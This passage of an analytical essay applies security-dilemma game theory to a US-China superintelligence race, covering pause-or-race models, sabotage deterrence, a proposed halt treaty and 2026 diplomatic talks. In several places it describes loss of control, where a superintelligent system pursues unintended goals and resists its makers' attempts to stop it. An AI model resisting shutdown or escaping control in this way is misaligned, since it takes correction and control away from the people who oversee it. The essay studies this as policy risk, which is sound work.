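Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. In each game, a computer paired two players at random. It told each player whether their own payoffs were peaceful or hostile, but gave only the probability that the other player was peaceful, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first issue was 0.2 to 2 times as large as the second, on which a player could earn up to a dollar. After the first issue, players also guessed whether the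 other was peaceful or hostile and earned 50 cents if they were right.

The signals worked as Kydd expected. Peaceful players accounted for fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals when the first issue was smallest, but nearly 85 per cent when it was largest. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated on the second issue most often when the first was of middling size. But they cooperated much less than the model predicted, which was that every peaceful pair would cooperate on the second issue in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, their rate of cooperation peaked at just over 40 per cent across the sizes of first issue, and even with high trust it peaked at 54 per cent. With low trust, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even when the stakes were favourable.

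Many peaceful players were too suspicious. They defected 43.4 per cent of the time when cooperating on the first issue was the better choice, given how the others actually played. With high trust and a first issue 0.6 times the size of the second, this lowered their average earnings from 91 to 65 cents. Players who defected in such conditions guessed the other's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes point out that experienced policymakers might do better than students, but nobody has shown that they would.

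A state that puts survival first will usually count as peaceful in Kydd's sense when the issue is whether to attack a rival with secure retaliation, but it may count as hostile when the issue is a treaty that is easy to violate. Goodwill could make it keep the treaty anyway. Compassion can also reduce the danger of a first strike, as in the earlier pre-emption example. But a rival can't see compassion directly, so a compassionate government would still have to prove it by taking a risk that a hostile one would refuse.

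## Does the argument hold for artificial superintelligence?

Judging a rival's intentions is even harder when neither side knows how dangerous its own technology will be. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, but the American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss it. Several writers argue that the two countries should be kept from racing to build it by their wish to survive.

That argument is in one respect stronger for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons, because a superintelligent system could destroy the nation that built it without any enemy being involved. The system might pursue goals that its makers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it, which AI researchers call loss of control. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had little to fear from its own atomic bombs, because a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. With superintelligence, a government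 that put survival first would have a reason to hold back even if it had no rivals.

But people disagree about how large this danger is. Waltz could say that leaders need little reasoning to fear nuclear weapons, because everyone knows what one did to Hiroshima, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system escape control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control, so about half or more thought the chance was lower.

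The winner of a race might also escape retaliation, because superintelligence might be able to find every missile submarine or disable the rival's missiles before launch. That would push the attacker's chance of success in the earlier first-strike calculation close to 1.

### Why racing might be self-defeating

In November 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build highly capable AI first. In reply, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) adopts two assumptions from people who favour such a race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that states put their own survival first and understand what is at stake. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

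China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, because it could remove their ability to retaliate. They might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's power use, construction and staff would probably give it away. Or its rivals might expect to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

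The same assumptions make loss of control more likely and more harmful. A system would have to improve extremely fast to give its makers a decisive advantage over rivals who are only slightly behind, so the makers would have little time to work out how to control it. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could probably also defeat America's.

Katzke and Futerman add that even a fully controlled system would give a few people in the United States enough power to ignore the courts and Congress. They consider this a danger to the country because the race is supposed to protect democracy. However, a president who cared mainly about staying in power might see it as a benefit.

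They conclude that superintelligence is an assurance game, in which both countries would prefer that nobody built it but each would race if it expected the other to. This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions. It is weaker if superintelligence would bring a large but not decisive advantage, because governments might still want the advantage and have less reason to fear being attacked for seeking it.

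*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, addresses that possibility for artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks. They doubt the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely, so they think the prize is smaller than supporters of a race suppose. Racing would still make nuclear war more likely and leave less time for safety research. They conclude that racing isn't in any nation's interest, and that cooperation could bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

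### Some risk of extinction against likely defeat

The wish to survive can also be a reason to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the American government thinks those two outcomes are equally bad, it builds, because the chance of such an outcome is 10 per cent if it builds and 20 per cent if it stops.

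The result depends on how bad defeat is compared with extinction. Suppose that a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that an American one would prevent China from building its own. The United States then does better by building if it thinks defeat is at least this bad:

| Chance that China builds it if the United States stops | How bad defeat must be, compared with extinction |
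|---|---|
| 5% | The United States never builds |
| 20% | 44% as bad |
| 50% | 11% as bad |
| 95% | 0.6% as bad |

If China is almost certain to build superintelligence anyway, stopping hardly reduces the risk of extinction and makes defeat very likely. A government might then accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction without being reckless or short-sighted. The last figure rises only to 11 per cent if we add a separate 10 per cent risk that an American project would cause a war as bad as extinction.

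Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement can change the first column. If the United States could be 95 per cent confident that China wouldn't build superintelligence, it would have no reason to build it either. But without that confidence, two governments that want to survive and reason correctly could each decide to build it.

Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first test burning up the atmosphere and ending humanity. A government that takes "survival" to mean its nation's independence, rather than humanity's continued existence, might make the opposite choice.

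### When would two rivals pause?

Katzke and Futerman don't calculate how large the danger has to be before a government would give up the prize. Roussel and colleagues do, with a model in which two states each choose once whether to race or to pause. It has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. It is 0 if they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − W.
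- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the system.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead or a burst of speed does less to decide who wins.

A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state that wins after pausing has none. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

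P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/σ).

Take two equal rivals (Δ = 0) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A's odds are multiplied by about 4.5, so its chance of winning is about 82 per cent. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

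This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so A pauses if it expects B to pause. If B races, A's chance of winning is 18 per cent if it pauses and 50 per cent if it races. Pausing is then worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so A pauses only if C is above about 8.9.

| Cost of lost control (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Equilibrium |
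|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this kind of outcome "Preemption", even though neither state attacks the other. The middle row is an assurance game, which they call "Trust". In the bottom row, "Safe Harmony", each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

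Their fourth outcome, "Subversion", needs a clear leader. If C is 3 but the gap is 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning by pausing and a 38 per cent chance by racing. Even after allowing for catastrophe, racing is worth about 0.15 to the laggard, compared with 0.12 for pausing, so it races. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger. A longer lead can therefore make a mutual pause harder.

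The model supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that governments need less trust when the danger is greater. If the rivals are equal and C is 2, each state will pause only if it is at least about 79 per cent confident that the other will too. The required confidence falls to 20 per cent if C is 5 and to 3 per cent if C is 8. A smaller prize also helps, because if W falls from 1 to 0.7, a state that expects its rival to pause will do so too once C is above 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect.

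### The danger that governments perceive

These results depend on how high governments think the risk is. Suppose that racing still raised a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but governments thought it carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. With W at 1, C would have to be above 6.8 before a state would join its rival in pausing. If governments thought the risk was 30 per cent, C would only have to be above 0.3.

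Two governments may also disagree about C. If A sets C at 3 and B sets it at 1, B races whatever A does. A can see this and would pause alone only if it set C above 8.9, so it races too. One sceptical government can therefore lead both to race, even though both want to survive.

C also depends on what a government means by survival. In a winner-takes-all contest, safe defeat has a value of 0 in the model and catastrophe has a value of −C. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction therefore has a C of 0, and it races. Katzke and Futerman describe states in almost this way when they say that being at an adversary's mercy counts as a worst case. In this model, self-preservation favours a pause only if the government thinks extinction is much worse than defeat.

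Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI systems, and 61 per cent of Americans polled that year said AI threatened humanity. Later that year, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks at Bletchley Park in England, and President Joe Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government.

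This is fairly weak evidence about how leaders would choose. Most of it concerns how likely a catastrophe is, which the model fixes at 15 per cent, rather than how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. Governments can also change course, as the United States did when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

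The model's "pause" is also milder than a ban. In the formulas, one state always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause, and the loser of a winner-takes-all contest still gets nothing. This is why a laggard with a 12 per cent chance of winning may prefer to race. If a lasting halt kept the present balance of power and each side valued that at 0.5, the laggard in the example would have no reason to race, because racing would get it only 0.15. The case for a real moratorium may therefore be stronger than it is in the model, if both sides expect the moratorium to last.

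Other simplifications probably make the model too optimistic. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more than two states. They also note that the loser of a real race might still build its own system, which would create another chance of losing control.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government that doesn't trust its rival to pause might try to make racing pointless. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed doing this through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks, then by bombing data centres if necessary. Since each state would expect this, none would make the attempt. They recommended building data centres away from cities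 and making clear in advance how a state would escalate.

This proposal needs only self-preservation and some foresight. Retaliation is also more credible than in the nuclear case, because the victim acts while it still has something to save. But sabotage does much less damage than nuclear retaliation, so it has to work much more reliably to deter. If winning is worth 1 to A and having its project wrecked would mean a loss of 0.2, A should start the project unless B has more than an 83 per cent chance of wrecking it. In the earlier nuclear example, a 2 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack.

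Sabotage would deter more strongly if it might lead to a larger war. If wrecking the project also brought a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, which A rated at −100, B would need only a 45 per cent chance of success. The threat would then rely on the same danger of escalation that makes nuclear crises frightening.

The main objection is that a government may not know when to strike. Unlike a nuclear test, an AI project produces no flash or seismic signal when it becomes dangerous. B may lose its chance if it waits too long, or start a war over an ordinary commercial system if it strikes early. The reasoning is the same as in preventive war, but with less evidence about how strong the rival will become. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that governments can discuss in advance which projects they would find intolerable, such as one that hands AI research over entirely to AI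 systems. That would reduce the uncertainty, but each government would still have to find out what was happening in the other's laboratories.

Sabotage also doesn't remove the danger from a nation's own system. A state that can stop its rivals from racing may still build superintelligence slowly and lose control of it. In an essay described by VOA, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

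### A halt with inspections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation, wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban the largest training runs, which use enormous amounts of computing power to create a model, and monitor smaller ones. They would also keep large groups of AI chips in registered facilities, check how the chips are used, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

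In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the institute's leading figures, explain why rivals might agree. They think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. The leaders of other nations don't want to die either, so they have the same reason to stop, whatever they think of the United States. This argument is very close to Russell's appeal to the nuclear powers. They also want enforcement, as Russell did. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike.

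One objection is that leaders will respond to this danger only if they believe in it. A leader who thought his scientists could control superintelligence would see a halt as a chance to get ahead in secret. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that leaders can come to understand the danger, and they point to how hard governments worked to avoid nuclear war once they understood what it would do. But governments had seen nuclear explosions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting for an equally clear demonstration of superintelligence would be fatal.

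Secret cheating would matter less if governments did share this belief, because a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would gain nothing from a hidden project, even if it stayed secret for 20 years. The inspections are mainly for governments that think they could control the system, and the earlier results on undetected cheating apply to those governments.

Katzke and Futerman discuss work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to expose cheating often reveal military secrets too. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy.

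AI in general fails both conditions. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet them, because it would need huge, visible data centres and nobody would depend on a system that didn't exist yet. The first reason is less convincing, because companies develop their most capable models as commercial products, and inspectors might find it hard to tell a superintelligence project from work on next year's chatbot. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could split training between many sites or needed far less computing power. The institute's draft treaty has the same weakness, and would probably be easier to verify now than after several more years of progress.

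### Restraint without threats

Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need air strikes or much other enforcement. In an assurance game, inspections only have to create initial confidence that the others will comply, and each year of compliance would add to it. They think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

Their critics think that a country that shows restraint would lose. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

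Supporters of restraint can reply that they want both countries to stop, while the American Enterprise Institute objects to one country stopping alone. But trust would be difficult, because an American official can't easily tell whether the Alibaba announcement reflects a government decision to race, a company's ambition or a slogan for investors. Chinese officials have the same problem with American companies.

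Governments can also reduce some of the danger while still competing. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside the rivalry. This requires much less trust than halting development, but each government would still have a reason to build superintelligence first.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have so far chosen this more modest approach. Their governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 but, according to Xiao, held nothing comparable for more than two years afterward. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in the United States that September, as part of a round of trade talks.

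Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next session would take place by November. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but given that change of terms, the name refers to AI in general. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, listed the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up the incident channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

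Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the two sides had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

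These steps could prevent a war that begins with a malfunction or a false alarm. If an AI system accidentally disrupted another country's power grid, for example, a quick warning might persuade that country's government that it wasn't under attack. But these steps don't limit the development of superintelligence. They also require governments to give up so little that, in Kydd's model of trust, a government planning to race would agree to them as readily as one that wanted to pause.

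The two governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. Bessent said in an interview that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right about the gap, the two countries may be closer to Subversion than to Trust in Roussel and colleagues' model, and China would need a stronger reason to pause than the United States. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
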